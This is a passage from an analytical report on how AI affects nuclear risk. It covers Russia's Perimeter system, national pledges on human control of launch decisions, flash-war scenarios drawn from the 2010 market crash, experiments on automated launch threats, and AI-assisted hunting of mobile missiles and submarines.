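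Chinese scholars have written about the risks at length. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when governments distrust each other, but that AI could also weaken a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Such writing draws heavily on Western research, so it reflects what Chinese experts have read more than what China's armed forces have built.

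### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia's Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the only known system that comes close to launching nuclear weapons automatically. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. Blair and the journalist David Hoffman brought that account to Western readers.

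On this account, leaders switch the system on during a crisis. Its sensors then look for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on home territory, while it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, it passes the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the missile forces while flying over the country.

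Yarynich maintained that the officers in the bunker made the final decision and that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. If he was right, Perimeter delegated authority to people, with a machine setting the conditions. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said publicly that the system existed and was on duty. Russia has officially confirmed little else. The description of how the system works comes from former insiders and concerns the Soviet version, and Russia has not disclosed whether officers are still in the bunker.

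The system as described would not need modern AI either, because a rule-based program of the 1980s could check its short list of conditions. Claims that Russia has since added machine learning are speculation.

Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The danger is that it could be triggered falsely, for instance if an accidental nuclear explosion coincided with a communications failure. Guests on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses a different motive for automation, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

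### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use. France has joined similar promises, also without describing what its systems contain.

India's official papers on military AI deal mainly with border security, terrorism and conventional war. A 2022 defence ministry report covers topics from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman found indications that Indian manufacturers use AI to produce nuclear-capable missiles, but this does not affect how India would decide to fire them. Indian diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman.

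Pakistan, Israel and North Korea reveal even less. According to SIPRI, all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI, but this does not establish that all nine are combining the two.

Because disclosure is uneven, counting documents could make the United States appear to use AI in its nuclear forces more than any other state, when it may only disclose more. Still, *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both Washington and Beijing as opaque about AI's role in NC3. Secrecy can also add to the danger. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that governments would assume the worst about a rival, for example that it had connected its early warning to an automatic launch system. A government that believed this might act on it, even if the rival had been cautious.

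### What the promises cover

Public promises could calm such fears, and they have become more common. In an undated paper, SIPRI reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed statements from seven, with no entry for Israel or North Korea. The statements differ in their wording and in which part of the process they cover.

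| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | Unclear |
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
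| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
| China, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field | Unclear |

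Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also endorsed the text agreed at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the broad wording of August 2022. China and India did not endorse that text, so Pakistan has accepted broader wording than either of them.

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi mattered because China had previously spoken only of human control over weapons in general. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, called it a valuable first step. The statement does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. A year later China went back to the phrase "relevant weapons systems", which Saalman takes as a sign that its position is ambiguous and could change. But that phrase may well include nuclear weapons, and China has not withdrawn the statement Xi made with Biden.

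Congress set a narrower US policy in Section 1638, under which AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decision. This covers the steps after the president decides, such as a launch crew turning keys, but not the briefing the president relied on. Members of Congress had introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

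The Trump administration published no review of nuclear policy in 2025, which left it unclear whether the American promise of 2022 still held. Its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in May, renewed the promise with a small change in wording. The 2022 text required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, while the new one requires a human for informing and executing it. On a strict reading, the old text would forbid software from scoring radar tracks unless a person checked the scores, whereas a single briefing officer might satisfy the new one. The change may only have been meant to shorten a long sentence.

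Russia describes human control as an important limit on military AI but opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it says, the term has no clear legal definition. The objection is fair, but it is weakened by Russia's not having proposed a definition. The NPT conference ended without an agreed document, so the American and Russian statements of 2026 remain separate national promises.

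The Rome appeal of July 2026 goes further than any of them. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) declares that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls on states to lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning and refrain from cyber operations against one another's NC3. The appeal is not binding, and it does not define "reckless", so any government could describe its own integration as careful.

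### What a launch rule leaves untouched

A promise that covers only the decision to launch would still let software rate confidence in a warning, write the president's briefing and reorder the list of strikes. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, argues that the gravest risks may come from such uses, in which AI shapes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts for them.

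The broader wording of August 2022 does cover the briefing, but it requires human involvement without specifying what those people must contribute. An analyst who approves every output in two seconds still counts as being in the loop, so even a strict reading doesn't rule out automation bias.

Nuclear promises do not cover every pathway to nuclear war. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and those weapons could strike satellites or command posts that also serve nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that the main international initiatives do not adequately address escalation through autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The Pentagon also plans to join its nuclear and conventional command networks, which would entangle them further. According to the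 Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, badly configured software for conventional forces could then contribute to an accidental launch.

A launch rule mainly prevents a fully automatic Perimeter and the last step of a flash war, in which machines on both sides would move from conventional to nuclear weapons without human approval. It does nothing about forged videos, the tracking of submarines or arms racing. The rule is still worth having, particularly as governments give up almost nothing by promising it.

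### Making human control testable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that the broad political principle of human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. To be testable, a safeguard has to be specific enough for an inspector, or at least the government's own auditor, to find that someone has failed to meet it.

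The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes, as minimum conditions, that decision-makers know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A military could test most of these conditions in exercises, for example by planting an error in the software's output and recording how many officers notice it, how long they take, and whether anyone overrules the software. A unit that did not catch the error would fail, regardless of how many people were involved in the decision.

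In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials, and independent audits. Another article in War on the Rocks calls for a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch. The limit would cover all errors, whether or not a human is in the loop. But accidental launches are too rare for engineers to measure their probability directly. They would have to combine the failure rates of many parts, including the chance that a frightened officer accepts bad advice, and the result would be little better than a guess. Such a limit would be more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying that one is safe.

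The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* and the Rome appeal both urge every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. A state can conduct such a review alone and in secret.

Lin doubts that states could verify limits on AI in one another's nuclear systems. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but they don't show what software a command centre runs, and a technician could change that software soon after inspectors left. No government would willingly show a rival its nuclear code, because the rival would look for weaknesses in it.

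One reply to Lin's objection is that some limits are worth keeping whatever the other side does. A country that refuses to let untested software judge missile warnings protects itself from its own false alarms, so it has little reason to cheat. This argument is much weaker where AI could give a military advantage, as in hunting submarines. Lin's objection applies fully there, because each side would gain by breaking a limit while the other observed it.

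Another reply is to begin with measures that do not require inspecting software. The European Leadership Network suggests voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control, advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and hotlines that also handle AI incidents. Saalman would start with particular functions, such as surveillance or predictive maintenance, because open sources describe these in all three countries surveyed, while official policy is too vague to compare. Such exchanges could not expose a state determined to cheat, but they could correct a mistaken belief that a rival had automated its launch system.

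Few such exchanges are under way. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has nevertheless started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The centre's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November, suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear matters may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear questions.

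## The theory of flash war and automated launch threats

The theory of flash war holds that automated systems could escalate a conflict too fast for people to intervene. Governments that promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch assume that this person will have time to think, and the theory challenges that assumption. No flash war has happened, so its theorists rely on an analogy with financial markets, fictional scenarios and arguments about how leaders behave.

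### From a book price to a market crash

*When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is an early statement of the idea. It begins with a textbook on fly genetics whose price on Amazon passed $23.6 million in April 2011. Two booksellers had left their pricing to software. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

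*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) credits the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research with using the term "flash war" in 2017. The institute meant the shorter cycle between decision and action that growing autonomy encourages. This is looser than the usual sense, because people might still be making the decisions. The term echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded.

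Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' reconstruction of that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who use very fast software to buy and resell, bought many of the first contracts. They hold only a small number of contracts at a time, so they soon sold again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program was written to sell faster when volume rose.

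By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the orders waiting to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could place, change or cancel orders but the exchange carried none out. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with letting buyers return. The contract was back near its earlier price by 3:08. But the pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

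Kirilenko and colleagues examined the transactions in the contract for that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the ordinary days. They and the other middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. Military writers find the crash alarming mainly because it did not require a broken or malicious program. Testing each program separately would not have revealed the problem.

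### What carries over to war

Rival armed forces could create a similar loop if each side's software treated the other's precautions as signs of an attack. If one side's program put supply units or satellites on alert, the rival's program would report it, and the rival's response would then become input to the first program.

The opposing armed forces would also know less about each other than the traders did, because armed forces conceal both their software and much of what it does. Traders did not know one another's algorithms, but they followed common rules and could see current prices and many of the waiting orders.

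Paul Scharre, in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018), stressed that regulators have installed circuit breakers in markets but that battlefields have none. The Chicago exchange could stop everyone at once because all trading in the contract passed through its computers, but nobody has that power over two enemies. Each government could build a pause into its own systems, but it would worry that the other side was still moving. The uneven recovery in 2010 also suggests that pausing one part of a conflict might not stop the rest. If only missile forces paused, for example, cyberattacks and satellite manoeuvres could continue. Nor can anyone reverse the sinking of a ship in the way that exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices.

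The comparison overstates the danger of war in one respect. The mutual fund let its program trade without human approval, but armed forces seldom let software attack without it. The exceptions are mostly short-range defences. Price and colleagues describe a rapid-firing gun on American warships that shoots at anything it detects as a target once an officer has switched it to automatic. Machines are most likely to act before people can intervene where the weapons work in seconds, as in cyberattacks and close-range combat. When a missile takes half an hour to arrive, even officials who decide slowly have some chance to act.

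### From a collision at sea to a nuclear strike

Price and colleagues, three American military officers, wrote about a fictional "flash war" set in the South China Sea in May 2024. In it, the United States and China both have software that merges intelligence and recommends what to do. Neither country lets the software authorise lethal force, but China has connected its software directly to logistics, cyber, satellite and energy systems, which can raise their own readiness without an order.

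| Local time | What happens | What AI has to control | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat and a Chinese ship collide. The Chinese ship sinks with secret sensors and weapons aboard, and an American carrier group enters the area ten minutes later | Nothing | Either government, by explaining its movements |
| By 04:47 | Chinese support systems go on alert, and American software reports the activity | China's support systems | Chinese officers, if the system waits for their approval |
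| 04:47–05:15 | American software suspects a coming strike on islands held by allies and recommends a show of force. American leaders order one | Analysis and advice | American leaders, who have up to 28 minutes |
| 05:15–05:20 | Chinese software takes the order for preparation to attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree | Analysis, advice and a prepared plan | Chinese leaders, who have five minutes |
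| 05:20:07 | Missiles are 73 seconds from the Philippines. American software recommends a limited nuclear strike | Analysis and advice | The president |
| By 06:24 | A limited nuclear exchange has killed millions and both sides have stopped fighting | Nothing further | Leaders on both sides, before each launch |

Software acts without approval only in the second row. After that, leaders authorise every use of force, so the story does not meet the strict definition of a flash war. It describes people in a hurry who trust their software too much. Price and colleagues wrote it this way to show that a rule against autonomous weapons would not have helped.

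The chain of events would also have been easiest to break at the second row. If a Chinese officer had had to approve the alert, a collision might not have triggered it. Beijing could also have told Washington that the measures were automatic, though Washington might not have believed it.

The least convincing step is at 05:20, when China's leaders start a war with the United States after five minutes' consideration. Price and colleagues compare the leaders' trust in the software to a driver's trust in a map application, which people follow without knowing how it chose the route. But drivers can check a map application on every journey, while leaders would have very few wars to check this software against and strong reasons to ask for a second opinion.

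Troops in the Philippines have 73 seconds to take shelter, but the president does not have to decide on a nuclear strike in that time. A strike could not stop missiles already in flight, and American submarines could retaliate an hour or a day later. A president who understood this could refuse to be rushed, although the software's alert would make it harder to notice that there is time to wait.

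Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, moves the story to the Taiwan Strait. The plot is so similar that the two versions are effectively one argument. The important addition is that China's truck-mounted nuclear missiles begin to move at about the time its automated logistics systems activate. Johnson does not explain who sent them out. If software did, it would have put nuclear forces on alert without a human decision. A true flash war could get that far without anyone giving software authority to launch. It could go further only if a state connected the software to the launch order.

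### Fast machines and hurried people

Peter W. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that AI has little to speed up in nuclear war. Commanders need fast software when they have to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, as American forces did when they hunted hidden Iranian launchers in 2026, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets well in advance. Scharre and Depp (2026) also write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

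This is a good reason to doubt that machines will trade nuclear strikes, but it hardly counts against the story by Price and colleagues, in which AI does the same planning and intelligence work that the Pentagon is now automating. The Iran war is little reassurance either. It involved a great deal of AI and did not become nuclear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to put on alert.

Slow procedures also give more protection in some countries than in others. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. SIPRI suggests requiring several layers of human authorisation before any nuclear use. This would be easiest for states that do not plan to launch on warning, because in states that do, each additional approval would use up some of the few minutes available.

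Singer's other main objection is that leaders would never let a machine make the launch decision, which is probably true of most leaders. But the leaders in both fictional wars kept that authority to the end, while losing time and reliable information.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how the prospect of a fast conventional war could change nuclear policy before any crisis began. A government that feared losing such a war within hours might adopt launch on warning, or authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. It would have plenty of time to make that choice in peacetime, but the choice would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Horowitz also gives the opposing case, that leaders like to keep their options open and that existing war plans already allow for a conventional defeat. Horowitz expects states that are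 confident of being able to retaliate to avoid the riskiest uses of AI.

Hypersonic weapons could leave people less time to decide, even if no software advised them. Singer considers boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, the most notable example. A rocket lifts a glider, which then manoeuvres towards its target with the help of AI-enabled navigation and control. These weapons can steer around sensors and so come much closer than ordinary intercontinental missiles before anyone detects them, though they are not much faster. Singer estimates that they cut the time for verifying an attack and responding from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

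In Blair's timeline, such a weapon would land before the president had begun to deliberate. This is probably too pessimistic for a large attack, because infrared satellites should still detect the rockets as they rise. But the defenders would lose early confirmation by ground radar and a reliable prediction of the target. They also might not know whether the weapon carried a nuclear warhead, since Johnson describes one Chinese glider as able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

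A ban on AI in nuclear command would leave such gliders flying, and Singer recommends that arms control begin with the delivery systems instead.

Horowitz and Johnson both hope that faster software could instead give leaders more time. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk, expects AI to greatly improve early warning, as long as the president keeps the launch decision.

In Blair's timeline, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the satellite data, so even instant software would raise the president's time to deliberate only from about seven minutes to ten. Most of the remaining delay is the time officers take to reach the president and the advisers, which better pattern recognition would not shorten. AI could save more time in a crisis that lasts for days, when staff have thousands of reports to read. But a government will use that time to think only if it does not fear that its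 rival will act first.

### Why a leader might give up control

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a situation in which a leader could gain from handing the launch decision to a machine. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if the rest of NATO intervenes. NATO has nuclear weapons too, so carrying out the threat could be ruinous for Russia, and its leader would have good reason to back down if NATO intervened anyway. NATO's leaders can foresee this and may therefore ignore the threat.

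The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the study behind their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could make a threat believable in the same way. Other methods, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or giving junior officers authority to fire, still depend on a person who might refuse. A computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to.

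Let *p* be the probability NATO assigns to Russia launching a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes, *L* the loss from that strike, and *C* the loss from abandoning Estonia. Ignoring everything else, NATO should give way if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Automation is meant to raise *p*. Because *L* is enormous, even a small increase in *p* could matter, so the threat could work even if NATO were not certain that the system existed.

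Russia's Perimeter was meant to avenge a nuclear attack, but the system in the Estonian case would protect a conventional invasion, so it would have to launch in response to ordinary military activity.

### What the experiments found

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument in three experiments on British participants, registering their hypotheses in advance. Each experiment described a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a version in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. In some cases Putin kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would fire automatically. Participants read that British and American intelligence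 had confirmed the arrangement.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each nuclear version. The explicit threat had a large effect even without automation. After the vague warning, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

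Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

The wording may have contributed to this effect, because participants read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second experiment on about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

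The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

| Average answer among MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin in control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
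| Chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one under Putin's control, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it. This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that, because the machine was unprecedented, they would have a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

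The MPs' answers also suggest that a leader could get most of the deterrent benefit without automation. Opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.39 points when the threat became explicit, and automation added only 0.18. With 117 participants, the second figure is a weak basis for predicting how a cabinet would behave.

Participants in the experiments had reason to believe the threat because the text they read presented it as genuine. A real government would have to persuade its enemy that the system existed and was switched on. It would be unlikely to share the source code, and it would have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz concede this, but reply that a public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and that spies or intercepted messages might support the claim. A leader who was losing a war, or was known to distrust the army, might also seem desperate enough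 to mean it.

### The dangers of an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such a system, and they expect most leaders to reject it. It could malfunction, as automated flight-control software did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. A hostile state or group could hack it to start a war. If it relied on machine learning, even its operators might not understand why it was about to fire, and automation bias could stop them from intervening. Explicit threats also have political drawbacks. In the first experiment, they made the public more afraid of Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

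The danger of an accident may even be part of the appeal of automated launch threats. *Out of the Loop Again* suggests that fear of a mistaken launch could encourage the target to back down. For the threat to work this way, the leader making it would have to accept some of the same risk.

An automated threat could also turn a flash war into a nuclear war without a human decision to launch. The system in the Estonian scenario fires at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. If its sensors mistook a routine patrol for an attack, or if NATO's own automated defences fired at a stray drone, the system could launch before anyone in Moscow had looked at the evidence. A leader in the South China Sea scenario could still refuse at the last moment, but a leader who automates the threat gives up that chance in advance to make the threat credible.

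States that fear losing their leadership in a first strike, or losing a conventional war quickly, have the most reason to take this risk. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as vulnerable nuclear powers that might find automation tempting. Autocrats might also prefer a machine to officers who could disobey, though they tend to dislike delegating.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would remove the defensive motive for automation. They also want governments to threaten sanctions against anyone who builds an automated launch system, and to agree on a binding ban on them. They admit that compliance with a ban might be impossible to verify. NATO would have the same difficulty verifying a Russian announcement of an automated system, and would have to decide what to do about Estonia without knowing whether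 the announcement was true.

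## The theory of first strikes: exposed weapons and vulnerable networks

Leaders have the most reason to automate a launch, or to fire on an uncertain warning, when they fear losing their weapons before they can use them. AI outside NC3 could create that fear by helping a rival find hidden missiles or disrupt the networks that carry launch orders. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to take away an enemy's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), cut the command network before an order to retaliate got through, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

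A real first strike would probably have to succeed in several ways at once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists five technical tasks that the attacker would have to complete together: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the silos, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the submarines, and intercept whatever was left. If each task independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be only 59%.

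### Hunting missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks because accurate warheads made silos vulnerable long ago. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation study (Geist and Lohn, 2018), describes an American research project of the late 1980s that was intended to use AI against such trucks. The software was meant to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bombers, but the AI of that period was not capable enough.

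Both the software and the sensors have improved greatly since then. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial satellites. The French SPOT satellites, launched from 1986, weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million each and had a resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. The 21 SkySats photograph a given place about six times a day, and their owner plans to raise this to as many as 30 times. Radar satellites can also produce images at night and through cloud.

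AI matters here because there are too many of these images for people to examine. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest. Software could compare satellite images with intercepted signals and other intelligence to narrow the area an attacker has to search. Developers would have plenty of images of Chinese launchers to train it on, since China displays them in parades in Beijing.

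However, a picture shows only where a truck was. A truck that travels at 40 kilometres an hour could move 160 kilometres between pictures taken four hours apart, or 32 kilometres between pictures taken 48 minutes apart. It also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. In ten minutes it could reach any point in an area of about 140 square kilometres, and in thirty minutes any point in an area nine times as large. The road network would rule out much of either area.

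Geist and Lohn found that good tracking would not be enough to ensure that an attacker could destroy missile trucks. In RAND's model, an attacker needed three of the larger American submarine warheads, or five of the smaller ones, to be confident of destroying one truck ten minutes' flight away. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby would be enough, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. But the defender would notice such forces gathering on its borders, and the chance to strike would last only minutes, so both sides would feel pressure to act first.

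Mistaking other vehicles for launchers increases the number of warheads an attack would use. Suppose software recognises 90 of 100 launchers but also mistakes 100 of 100,000 ordinary trucks for launchers. It would report 190 targets, more than half of them trucks. At three warheads per target, the attack would use 570. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, write that the United States deploys about 1,800 warheads, and planners generally assign two to every enemy silo.

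The defender can make this harder, often cheaply. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, decoys, and short moves at night or under cloud. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that fairly simple countermeasures might defeat an American plan to track Chinese launchers with space radar. But Li did not think the launchers were certain to survive, given the size of the American arsenal, and found that neither country could be completely confident.

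Mobile launchers are easiest to destroy while they are in garrison. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep them there in peacetime, so an attacker who achieved complete surprise would hardly need to track them. AI tracking matters mainly once a crisis has begun and the launchers have left garrison.

### Why finding nine in ten is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker finds 90 of them. If the attacker destroys every launcher it finds, ten are left, enough to devastate ten cities. If only 90% of its attacks succeed, 19 are left. The table shows how close to perfect the attacker would have to be, assuming each launcher's fate is independent of the others.

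| Chance of finding and destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice, the launchers' fates would not be independent, because one good decoy design might save many of them and one broken code might expose them all. The attacker could not find out in advance how a strike would turn out, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real targets.

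Missile defence could change the result. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of the ten surviving missiles, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping them all. If 19 survived, about three would probably get through. These figures overstate how well the defence would work because they leave out decoys, which Winter-Levy notes are often much cheaper than additional interceptors. They also leave out submarines, each of which might carry as many as 200 warheads.

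A cautious attacker would therefore hold back. But the defender might fear an attack anyway, because an attacker who already expected a nuclear war would rather face ten warheads than a hundred. According to Acton and Panda, American war plans include preemptive strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage to the United States and its allies. The defender also doesn't know whether the attacker can find 50 of its launchers or 99. It has 100 missiles if it fires first and perhaps ten if it waits, so it would be strongly tempted to fire early in a crisis.

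Pimpale expects missile defence to improve dramatically if one country gains a large lead in AI, because AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. However, this example assumes a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the United States has historically needed several interceptors for each warhead.

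Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies make even a tenfold cost cut look ambitious. If AI did all their research and administration for free, the companies would still spend between 31% and 51% of what they spend now. Pimpale replies that much of this remainder also pays for office work and overpriced components. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider space-based interceptors a poor choice because constellations would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of them, and because Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures.

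### Why submarines are harder to find

To destroy a missile submarine, a navy has to search a large area, detect a faint signal, identify its source and follow it until the attack. It has to do this simultaneously for every submarine on patrol. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Software can pick out fainter sounds, but making it more sensitive also produces more false alarms.

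Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors help the side that is hiding. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in protected waters near home, called bastions. Russia and China can install sensors, mines and underwater drones there far more easily than the United States can, because for the United States those waters are distant and hostile.

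In the newest technical assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) also considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez found that only one of the technologies that supposedly threaten submarines would improve detection, the use of AI to process the sounds that listening devices pick up, and that this would be an evolutionary advance. At an MIT seminar, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today, while satellites and lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, would need implausibly large advances.

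Pimpale disagrees about satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and Pimpale says that some lidar can detect submarines 200 metres down in clear weather. A dense constellation of satellites could search with both, and underwater drones could then follow any submarines it found. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, also suggested that AI and drone ships could leave submarines few places to hide by the 2030s. An attacker would need to find every submarine at once, so wakes that are detectable only in certain conditions would not help much, but they might still worry the country that owns the submarines.

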